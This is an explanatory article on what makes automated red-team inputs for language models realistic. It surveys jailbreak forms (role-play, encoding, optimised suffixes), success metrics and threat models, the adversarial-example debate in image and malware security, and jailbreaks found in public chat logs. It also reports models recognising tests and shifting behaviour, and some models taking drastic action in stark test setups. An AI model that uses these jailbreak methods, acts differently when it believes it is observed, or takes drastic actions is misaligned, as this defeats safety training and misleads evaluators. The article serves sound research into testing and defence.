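# How Realistic Automated Red-Team Inputs Must Be to Matter for Safety

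## What counts as a realistic red-team input?

In artificial intelligence, red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, either by hand or with a program. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text in reply to a written prompt. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime, and red teamers look for prompts on which that training fails. Some of these prompts look like messages anyone might type, while others end in a run of broken words and punctuation that nobody would write unaided. Researchers disagree about how much a failure on the second kind matters.

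*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending teams to probe classified computer systems as an attacker would. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary evaluation to running existing software tests, and red teaming to finding new bugs and writing tests for them.

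### How automated red teaming works

An automated red-teaming system has three parts: a generator that writes candidate inputs, the target model that answers them, and a judge that decides whether each answer counts as a failure. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built an early version at DeepMind. They prompted a language model to generate questions that might open a conversation. Half a million of these questions drew 18,444 offensive replies from the target chatbot, a rate of 3.7%. They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply, and the rate passed 40%. By then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The generator was mostly producing variants of one successful line of questioning, so the higher rate came from a much narrower set of inputs.

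Generators have since grown a great deal. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker trained against a population of defending models that were learning at the same time. The training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material, such as a web page, that a model reads while working for somebody else.

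A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its safety training should refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task as a search problem:

find P in T such that Judge(LLM(P), G) = True

Here G is the harmful goal, P is the prompt, LLM(P) is the model's reply, and T is the set of token sequences of any length. Tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads. The definition does not require P to be readable.

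The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks, or of target requests, that produce a reply the judge classes as compliance. The choice of denominator matters. If a tester tries ten attacks on one request and one works, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack succeeds. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, sample five replies to each candidate prompt and keep the prompt only if all five are harmful. Judges also vary in accuracy. When Chao and colleagues compared six of them with the majority vote of three human experts, a judge that matched fixed phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best language-model judge about 91%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not reproduce some published rates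 and partly blamed the lack of a standard definition of success. Some studies count every reply that is not an outright refusal, while others count only replies that serve the harmful purpose.

Every such test also assumes a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can do and can afford. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who can send a single message and cannot see inside the model. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker alter one search result or a few unprotected files, and query the target a limited number of times. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) limits what the attacker can afford by using accessible techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and putting off stronger ones that are often more complex and expensive.

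### Four meanings of "realistic"

Researchers use "realistic" in at least four senses, often without saying which.

**The text is fluent.** Fluency is how closely a text resembles natural writing. The common measure is perplexity, which scores how improbable a text is under a language model, so gibberish scores far higher than prose. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

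**The input is likely to appear in traffic.** Fluent text can be rare in chatbot traffic, as a polished paragraph of medieval theology would be, while misspelt half-questions are common. Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, try to measure resemblance to traffic directly. They train a small language model on real user prompts, then divide the perplexity of those prompts by the perplexity of the generated attacks. They call this ratio fidelity, and a higher value means the attacks more closely resemble what users type. Fidelity still measures resemblance to only one collection of chats, and a prompt can closely resemble user messages even if no one has ever sent it. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) gives the generator a description of a person to write as, either an expert red teamer or a regular user, because earlier generators varied topic and attack style without accounting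 for whom the prompts were supposed to represent.

**An input can be realistic in the sense that an attacker could produce and send it.** This depends on the threat model and hardly at all on the wording. Gibberish pasted into a chat box qualifies, but a natural-sounding sentence in a file that no outsider could edit does not. Similarly, an attacker may control part of a web page that a model visits, but not the format of the model's own search tool. Wallace and colleagues therefore run automatic checks on each attack and give the generator no reward for one that breaks such limits.

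**The surrounding situation looks like real use.** Models can often tell when they are being tested, and this evaluation awareness may change how they behave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model recognises a test and acts on that knowledge, its behaviour in the test may not reflect its behaviour in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort recorded sessions into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It recognised the tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions.

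Making the situation more realistic also changes which failures appear. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the test in 10% of pairs, whereas a perfect imitation would be picked in about 50%. The figure was 26% after the simulator revised each of its moves for realism. Sonnet 4.6 tended to meet openly announced harm in the original tests and refuse it, but in the revised tests it more often went along with harm buried in routine work. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour in the revised tests, largely because they no longer contained the stark set-ups that had provoked it into drastic action.

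A model can recognise an attack without recognising that it is in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records how often a model named Beam remarks that it is being tested. On most safety tests, Beam did this as often as it did on deployment prompts. The exception was jailbreak tests, where the rate was higher because Beam sometimes said outright that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Beam could say the same about a real attack outside testing, so a high count on jailbreak tests is weak evidence that the tests were contrived.

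### One request in four forms

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a mild example, a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, both refused to answer when asked plainly.

A second form uses role-play, asking the model to play a character who would answer the question. This takes no technical skill. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites a catalogue of such prompts written by ordinary users as evidence that real threats extend well beyond the output of search programs.

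The third form uses a standard computer encoding to turn the question into an unreadable string of letters and digits. Claude v1.3 refused the plain question but answered the encoded one. Wei and colleagues think the model had learned the encoding from its general training data, while its much narrower safety training probably contained nothing like it. They call this mismatched generalisation.

In the fourth form, the question stays legible but an optimised string follows it. The best-known version, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is found by searching for the tokens that make the model most likely to begin its reply with an affirmative phrase. This search needs the model's internal weights, which outsiders lack for closed models such as GPT-4, but they can run it on an open model and try the resulting string on a closed one. When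 Chao and colleagues tried strings found on the open model Vicuna, the strings worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4.

| Form of the request | Fluent? | Likely in traffic? | Can an attacker send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | Yes | Yes, anyone |
| Role-play | Yes | Less so, though users write and share such prompts | Yes, anyone |
| Encoded | No | Rarely | Yes, with a free converter |
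| Optimised string attached | Only the question itself | Very rarely, unless a string spreads | Yes, by running a search or copying a result |

The table has no column for the situation because an input's wording doesn't determine it. Any of the four inputs could come up halfway through a genuine conversation. Even the plain question, the most natural of the four, has an unrealistic situation when a tester sends it alone, as one item in a long list of forbidden requests.

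### What a deployed model receives

Most inputs to a model in public use are ordinary traffic from people who are not trying to make it break its rules. Some people ask for something harmful without disguising it, and others send deliberate attacks. These groups can be hard to tell apart, since a road worker might ask the stop-sign question in good faith.

Models can fail on plainly worded harmful requests as well as on attacks. Maple and colleagues, working for the industry consortium MLCommons, put 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first plainly and then in jailbreak form. The share of unsafe replies was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the jailbreaks. Three of the five larger models did worse on the plain versions, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asks for. The 11.08% does not estimate how often models fail in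 daily use, because the researchers had picked requests that at least two of twelve models had already answered unsafely.

Two ways of summing up failure follow from this picture, and both start from a single input. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that meets a refusal 99 times may succeed on the hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that one sampled answer to a given input shows the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Writing p(x) for that chance and f(x) for the share of traffic that input x makes up:

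average-case failure = the sum of f(x) × p(x) over all inputs

worst-case failure = the largest p(x) among inputs an attacker can reach

Average-case and worst-case failure rates can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model receives a million messages. It fails on one in 100,000 of the 990,000 ordinary messages, one in 100 of the 9,900 plain harmful requests, and half of the 100 attacks. That gives about 10, 99 and 50 failures, for a total of 159 and an average-case rate of 0.016%. If the best attack works 95% of the time, the worst-case rate is 95%. Repairing every failure outside the attacks would remove more than two thirds of the total but leave the worst case unchanged. Blocking the best attack, if it was sent only once, would prevent about one failure. Neither measure includes severity, which must also be considered when deciding what to repair first.

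The number of queries also matters. Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance of at least one failure across n queries, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces a failure. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the aggregate risk is about 63%.

### Test what users send, or whatever can be sent

One reason to test what users send is that testers have limited time and money. Perez and colleagues wanted to find failures that users might encounter, so they asked for well-formed language and set aside the "nonsensical character sequences" that other search methods produce. Hu and colleagues say that the priority in real deployments is to refuse harmful requests from actual users. Attackers may not need exotic inputs either, since Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated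 than those in academic papers. Williams and colleagues criticize conventional test suites because a success rate on prompts chosen to cause failure gives little idea of how often a model will fail after release. A developer who trains a model to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks may also end up with one that refuses harmless requests.

The case for testing whatever can be sent is that attackers choose their inputs. An input that was rare last month may be common next month if somebody posts it online, and Wei and colleagues observed that people were already finding and sharing jailbreaks this way. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a wide gap between looking safe in casual use and being safe under attack, and argues that with millions of interactions a day, even a low success rate means a steady supply of harmful answers for anyone willing to keep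 trying. Sampling from traffic can also miss the failures that matter most. Williams and colleagues concede that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of seeing it is about one in ten.

Part of the disagreement disappears once the purpose is clear. Estimating how often a product will break its rules next month requires inputs weighted like traffic, while finding out what a determined person could extract does not. Some disagreement remains because both kinds of testing share a budget, and because hardly anyone who says "whatever can be sent" means it literally. Chao and colleagues accept attack strings of any length, however strange, but they do not let attackers rewrite the developer's standing instructions or write the first words of the model's reply. Each group sets limits on what its attacker can control,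 and security researchers were already arguing about those limits when the targets were image classifiers.

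## Why do security researchers disagree about realistic threat models?

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly, changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and found that the classifier then mislabelled them. Researchers call inputs built to cause such mistakes adversarial examples. Thousands of papers followed, and many presented such inputs as a danger to real systems. A common illustration was an altered stop sign that a self-driving car would misread. Security researchers have argued ever since about whether anyone would attack a real system this way.

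### The small-perturbation game

Most of the papers on defences used the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image x with the correct label y, and may add a change δ no larger than some limit ε. The attacker then looks for

the δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L measures how wrong the classifier is and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. One common limit allows each colour value to change by at most about 3% of its range. The usual attack follows the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each value to make the classifier more wrong. Computing the gradient exactly requires access to the model's internals, but an attacker without access can estimate it from repeated queries or compute it on a similar model.

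Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what security problem these rules described. They found well over fifty papers that used the rules, hardly any of which discussed a real system at length, and dismissed such work as "toy games". Real attackers rarely have to start from an image that somebody else picked at random or make their changes invisible, as these rules require. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks into five classes by what the attacker is allowed to send.

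| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could notice | None that they found compelling |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match streamed past a copyright filter |
| Any input that would not arouse a person's suspicion | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
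| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The top row is the closest match to the standard rules, but real pirates don't need it. They crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers know the copy is pirated and will tolerate the changes. The stop sign example is unrealistic too, because subtly altering a sign takes expertise and may not fool the car, whereas anyone can knock the sign over, and that always works. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs also blow over in the wind.

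Gilmer and colleagues then tested the leading defence against small changes to images of handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken it under the standard rules. They changed only the background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit legible. The defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, typically after about six tries, and needed no knowledge of the model.

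They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences made more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended model, so they were easier to attack this way. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this in a section under his name. He argued that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that the number of errors usually matters little. An optimiser may quickly find an error that random sampling would almost never find.

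Goodfellow's answer was to weigh the two kinds of error by how often attackers turn up. If attackers supply a share a of the inputs, a defence reduces total errors when

a × g > (1 − a) × c

where g is the improvement in the error rate under attack and c is the extra error rate on ordinary inputs. In one published comparison, a defence was worth having only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. A defence that cost 2 percentage points on ordinary inputs and gained 26 under attack would break even at about that level. The sum treats all errors as equally costly, which they seldom are.

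Gilmer and colleagues concede that errors found by optimisation "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible". They want researchers to present work on tiny perturbations as a contribution to machine learning, unless those researchers can name the attacker it would stop.

### What phishers did

People who ran large systems had similar doubts. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues examined deployed systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. They concluded that small-perturbation attacks were not a significant concern and that much cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models.

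*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) searched a security company's records for adversarial examples. The company's detector examined screenshots of web pages for phishing, in which a criminal imitates a trusted site to steal passwords or other details. The researchers considered only the 40 most commonly imitated sites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers inspected about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The detector had been uncertain about the pages they discarded only because those pages differed from its training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

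All 100 candidate pages relied on simple tricks, and some used more than one. The phishers restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 and used a different logo on 12. Phishers have used some of these methods against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had computed a gradient to make these pages. They could not be certain, because a lucky guess and an optimised change can look the same, and they end their paper by allowing that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients".

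The way the researchers chose the pages adds to the doubt. All the pages came from cases in which the detector's classification was uncertain, so an attack that made it classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also picked their candidates by eye, a method likely to miss changes designed to be hard to see. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common and sometimes work, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

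### Why the records are nearly empty

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. There may have been so few because hardly anyone had tried such attacks, because victims had failed to notice them, or because attackers had found easier ways to get what they wanted. These explanations have different consequences for a developer.

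Few people may have tried these attacks because few had the necessary access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, which the textbook gradient attack requires. For attacks that don't need the model's internals, 34.6% reported that outsiders had the required access. Even then, systems tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Of the 11 published attacks compared in the paper, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. Grosse and colleagues judged that researchers are often "too generous" to the attacker, and that low exposure might help explain why there have been few incidents. But all six types of attack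 they studied were possible against some of the systems, so the survey is no reason for a company with an exposed system to feel safe.

An attacker who can submit inputs may still learn little from the results. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence against spam at Facebook. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content itself, with the kind of model that academic researchers usually attack. A spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked a post, and the same post may get different responses on different occasions, so estimating a gradient from these responses would be very hard.

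Failure to notice attacks is harder to assess. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 1 to 100 how detectable an attack would be, but the answers clustered around 50 and could not be used for analysis. Apruzzese and colleagues called for better forensic methods to address this difficulty. Until investigators can tell an optimised input from a guessed one, an incident database will undercount optimised attacks by an unknown amount.

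The best-supported explanation is that cheaper methods were enough. The phishing pages are direct evidence for it, and it makes economic sense. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security firm Sophos, argued that optimisation costs an attacker less than building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them. He also asked why his company should prioritise adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors.

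This argument can be put as a sum. If an attacker makes n attempts, each costing c and succeeding with probability p, and a success is worth V, then

expected profit = n × (p × V − c) − F

where F is the one-off cost of building the tool. Take some invented figures. A successful phishing page is worth $100. Blurring a logo costs $10 a page, needs no tool and works 20% of the time, for an average profit of $10. An optimised attack costs $2,000 to develop and $1 a page to run, and works 80% of the time. Someone with a handful of pages should blur logos, but someone with 29 or more should build the tool. If the detector improves until blurring works only 5% of the time, blurring loses money, and the tool becomes the only profitable choice for anyone with at least 26 pages.

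The economic argument therefore explains what attackers do now but is a poor guide to what they will do after a defender closes the cheap routes. It also depends on measuring cost properly. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which competitors altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fully succeeded, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team, which used the fewest, was two experts who finished on day 42, while the team that used the most had apparently automated its attack and probably spent little human effort. The third-placed competitor worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners' finishing date exaggerates their labour, because they deliberately waited to see how others were doing. Even so, the ranking by queries is weak evidence of which attack would cost a criminal least.

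Academic researchers had given such matters little attention. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 relevant papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their experiments, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% tested a real system, and 27% never mentioned cost.

### The case for assuming the worst

Researchers have often gone wrong by assuming a weak attacker, too. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the model. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, for instance by adding randomness or a step with no usable gradient. Standard attacks rely on the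 gradient, so they failed, even though the classifier could still be fooled.

Athalye and colleagues got round these obstacles by averaging over the randomness or substituting a smooth approximation for the awkward step. They broke six of the defences completely and one partly, each under the threat model its inventors had set. One team had dismissed a stronger attack on its randomised defence as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues carried one out, the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Both defences whose claims survived used adversarial training, which trains a model on attack inputs so that it handles them correctly. The better of the two still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

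The designer of a defence has to show that no attack can work, since a single working attack is enough to break it. Athalye and colleagues concluded that every defence should be tested against an adaptive attack, one redesigned with knowledge of that defence. They would also assume that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can send it queries. They saw no point in limiting the attacker's computing power, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust.

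This shows that a low attack success rate means little if the tester did not try hard, though it does not show that criminals will attack image classifiers with gradients. The same holds under any rules about inputs, so a tester who permits only natural-looking attacks still has to search for them as hard as a determined attacker would. Evtimov and colleagues, though sceptical about small perturbations, agreed that attackers adapt. A tester who uses a fixed benchmark assumes that an attacker's abilities never change, and a defender who retrains a model on each new trick still has to respond to the next one.

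Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) accepted Gilmer's objection but kept the worst-case standard in the contest they proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Competitors would build a model to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers with full access to the model could submit any picture. An attack would count if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the model confidently gave the other answer. Models could decline to answer when unsure, but had to be right on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake would defeat a model, and the first model to go 90 days undefeated would win half the prize money.

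Brown and colleagues argued that a model that never makes a confident mistake would be protected against accidents as well as attacks. This is true of a complete guarantee, which covers ordinary pictures too, but a partly hardened model may not gain a proportional share of that benefit. The proposal also depends on people agreeing on the right answer, and Brown and colleagues acknowledged that such a guarantee might be possible only for tasks where they do.

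### A production malware detector

Researchers on the worst-case side still needed an example of a working product that an attacker would sensibly target with a gradient attack. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found one in Gmail. It's impractical for Google to run every malware scanner on every attachment, so Gmail used a small neural network called Magika to help identify each file's type and route it to a suitable scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs. Fooling Magika is much easier than hiding malicious code from the right scanner. Google had also published Magika, and Gmail was running the same version, so an outsider could compute its gradients exactly.

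Nasr and colleagues adapted the search method that produces optimised strings for chatbots. By changing 13 bytes, they got Magika to misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats while keeping each file valid. With Google's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their own accounts. These results directly counter the claim that gradients are never the easiest route.

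The result has limits. For the full demonstration, the researchers had to remove the file's extension, which would stop the recipient from opening it on some computers. They also began with a PDF that popular antivirus scanners had failed to detect. The attackers were researchers, several of them Google employees, so the study shows that criminals have an opportunity but doesn't show that any have used it.

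Their remedy, now used in Gmail, makes attacks harder by scrambling the data with a secret key before the model reads it. A well-resourced attacker without the key would have to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika robust enough that it was no longer the weakest part of the system, and did not claim to have solved adversarial examples. They decided against adversarial training because it made the model less accurate for ordinary users. Training against 10-byte changes lowered accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes brought it below 90%.

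### Which arguments carry over to language models

Anyone can type any text into a public chatbot, so much of what made the image attacks implausible does not apply. The attacker has no original picture to preserve and, in a direct conversation, no bystander to deceive. This attacker belongs in one of the last two rows of Gilmer's table. The 2018 complaint was that researchers limited their attackers to changes that real attackers had no reason to prefer, and requiring red-team prompts to read naturally could repeat that mistake. Prompt injection differs because someone else may read the planted text, and odd wording could expose the attack.

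The findings about access apply poorly to language models. Grosse and colleagues did not survey people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and a public chatbot is about as exposed as a system can be. Anyone can also download an open model and compute its gradients. The lesson from Facebook's layers applies to chatbots that a company runs on its own servers, where it can limit queries, close accounts and filter replies. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of a system, and recommended cutting them off after several bad inputs, which a company cannot do when the attacker is running a downloaded model.

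The economic argument still applies to jailbreaks, but with different numbers. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation needed by different jailbreak methods can vary by orders of magnitude, so a success rate for a fixed number of queries may not show whether an attack is worth its cost. It proposes plotting the risk of a successful attack against the total computation the attacker has used. This need not conflict with the view of Athalye and colleagues that ten seconds is no better than one, since a difference of a thousandfold or more could make an attack too expensive for some people. Computation is only part of the expense, however. If a jailbreak works for many users and requests, one person can pay to find it and everyone else can copy the text for free.

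Chatbot attackers also have simpler options, much like knocking over a stop sign. A person has no reason to run an optimiser if a simple role-play prompt gets the answer, or to use the chatbot at all if the same answer is in a library. Developers should ask what an attack gives a person beyond the easiest alternative, whatever the attack looks like.

Finally, attacks are easier to detect in text than in images. A chatbot's operator can keep the exact words of each message, and a string of gibberish is easier to notice than a slightly altered photograph. If a large set of logs contained no such strings, that would be fairly good evidence that users of that service were not sending them, though fluent text produced by an optimiser could still go unnoticed.

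## What do chat logs show about jailbreaks and harmful requests?

Companies that run chatbots keep most of their logs private, so outside researchers rely heavily on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each holds about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now. In both, people ask for sexual or abusive text and sometimes paste in jailbreaks they found online. Estimates of how common this is depend on what the researcher counts and who was using the site.

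### Who supplied the conversations

For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots, powered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers publish what they typed. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, a rough count of users. The largest groups of users were in the United States, Russia and China.

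*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, collected between April and August 2023. They took place on a free website where visitors could talk to any of 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors consented through the site's terms of use. Nearly half the conversations were with the default model, Vicuna-13B, an open model with no safety training.

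Neither set of visitors is a fair sample of chatbot users. Zhao and colleagues think most of their visitors had some connection to the IT industry, and links posted on Reddit brought in more people from particular forums. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to type things they would avoid on a site that required registration. Asking for consent probably had the opposite effect, since anyone with a criminal purpose had a good reason to leave on learning that the researchers might publish the conversation.

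### Toxic text, harmful requests and jailbreaks

Studies of chat logs often conflate four things. Toxic text is obscene, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit. A harmful request is one the model should refuse, however politely it is worded. A jailbreak attempt adds a technique meant to get past the refusal, and a successful jailbreak is an attempt that gets the harmful answer.

Toxic language, harmful requests and jailbreak attempts don't always occur together. Someone who swears at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet has written toxic text but hasn't asked for anything harmful. The question about cutting down a stop sign is a harmful request, though it contains no rude words. Encoding the question makes it a jailbreak attempt as well, and most classifiers then treat it like a string of random letters.

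Researchers also disagree about whether a jailbreak requires intent. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, define a jailbreak by the attacker's goal, which is to make the model depart from what its developer intended, and they record the outcome separately. By this definition, a user who tricks an English-to-Spanish translation app into answering in Hindi has jailbroken it, though the result harms nobody. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, count as a jailbreak any conversation that ends in harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, "regardless of user intent". They chose this definition because intent is hard to measure reliably in logs, as it is, but their jailbreaks therefore include conversations in which the user was not trying to break anything.

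### How much of the text is toxic

Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers over WildChat. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged 8.12% of user messages. OpenAI's Moderation service, which scores text for categories such as sexual content, hate and violence, flagged 6.05%. Both classifiers flagged only 3.73% of the messages, and at least one flagged 10.46%.

So the tools agreed on little more than a third of the messages that either one flagged. The obvious explanation is false alarms, but when the researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged, most were in fact toxic. Each tool was therefore missing a good deal. Ecologists use a similar overlap between two counts to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same sum gives

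8.12% × 6.05% ÷ 3.73% ≈ 13%

as the true share of toxic user turns. This assumes that the tools never raise a false alarm and that their misses are unrelated. Neither assumption is safe. False alarms would make 13% too high, while a tendency to miss the same subtle messages would make it too low.

Moderation flagged 88.51% of the toxic user turns as sexual. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, about 62% were requests for help with writing. Much of the toxic traffic would be acceptable to a developer that permits erotic fiction but would violate the rules of one that forbids it.

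The same service flagged 3.08% of user turns in a sample of 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. With about two user turns per conversation, the sampling error is roughly three quarters of a percentage point either way. Zheng and colleagues had reported a higher rate for the full collection, 5.4% (54,427 conversations), but they counted every conversation with at least one flagged message from either the user or the model. They expected the true rate to be higher still, because the service had missed many harmful conversations that they found. For LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), four researchers labelled a sample of messages to Vicuna themselves.

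The rate of flagged messages depends heavily on where the text comes from. Moderation flagged 0.53% of user turns in Open Assistant, where volunteers wrote prompts for a shared project, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, where people chose which of their own ChatGPT conversations to share. WildChat's rate is almost 40 times ShareGPT's, even though both contain real conversations with ChatGPT models and were checked with the same classifier. None of these percentages alone represents what users send in general.

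### Jailbreaks copied from the internet

Zhao and colleagues also searched WildChat for jailbreaks circulating online and found many exact copies. They reported the seven most prominent, using the nicknames users had given them. The best known, "Do Anything Now", tells the model to play a character with no rules. Judging by their names, several of the others were for producing erotica.

| Jailbreak | Users | Occurrences | Occurrences per user | Success |
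|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 211 | 3,903 | 18.5 | 61.82% |
| Do Anything Now | 531 | 2,337 | 4.4 | 15.83% |
| NsfwGPT | 294 | 1,684 | 5.7 | 68.34% |
| EroticaChan | 88 | 883 | 10.0 | 65.91% |
| 4chan user | 56 | 408 | 7.3 | 60.78% |
| Alphabreak | 72 | 356 | 4.9 | 38.42% |
| JailMommy | 45 | 274 | 6.1 | 71.16% |

The 211 users of Narotica were about 0.1% of the addresses in WildChat but accounted for 40% of the occurrences in the table, more than 18 each. Do Anything Now had two and a half times as many users, who sent it about four times each. A developer who ranked jailbreaks by number of users instead of messages would therefore start with Do Anything Now instead of Narotica.

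Zhao and colleagues counted a success whenever either classifier flagged the reply, so the success column shows how often a jailbreak produced toxic text. This measure suits a jailbreak for writing erotica better than it suits Do Anything Now, because calm, accurate instructions for a crime might not register as toxic. Do Anything Now's low success rate of 15.83% could mean that OpenAI had trained its models to resist the most famous jailbreak, or that people were using it for things the classifiers could not detect.

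Judging replies by their content rather than by keywords can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests in languages that are scarce in training data. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge matched keywords, and 2.7% when a language model scored the same kind of reply against detailed instructions.

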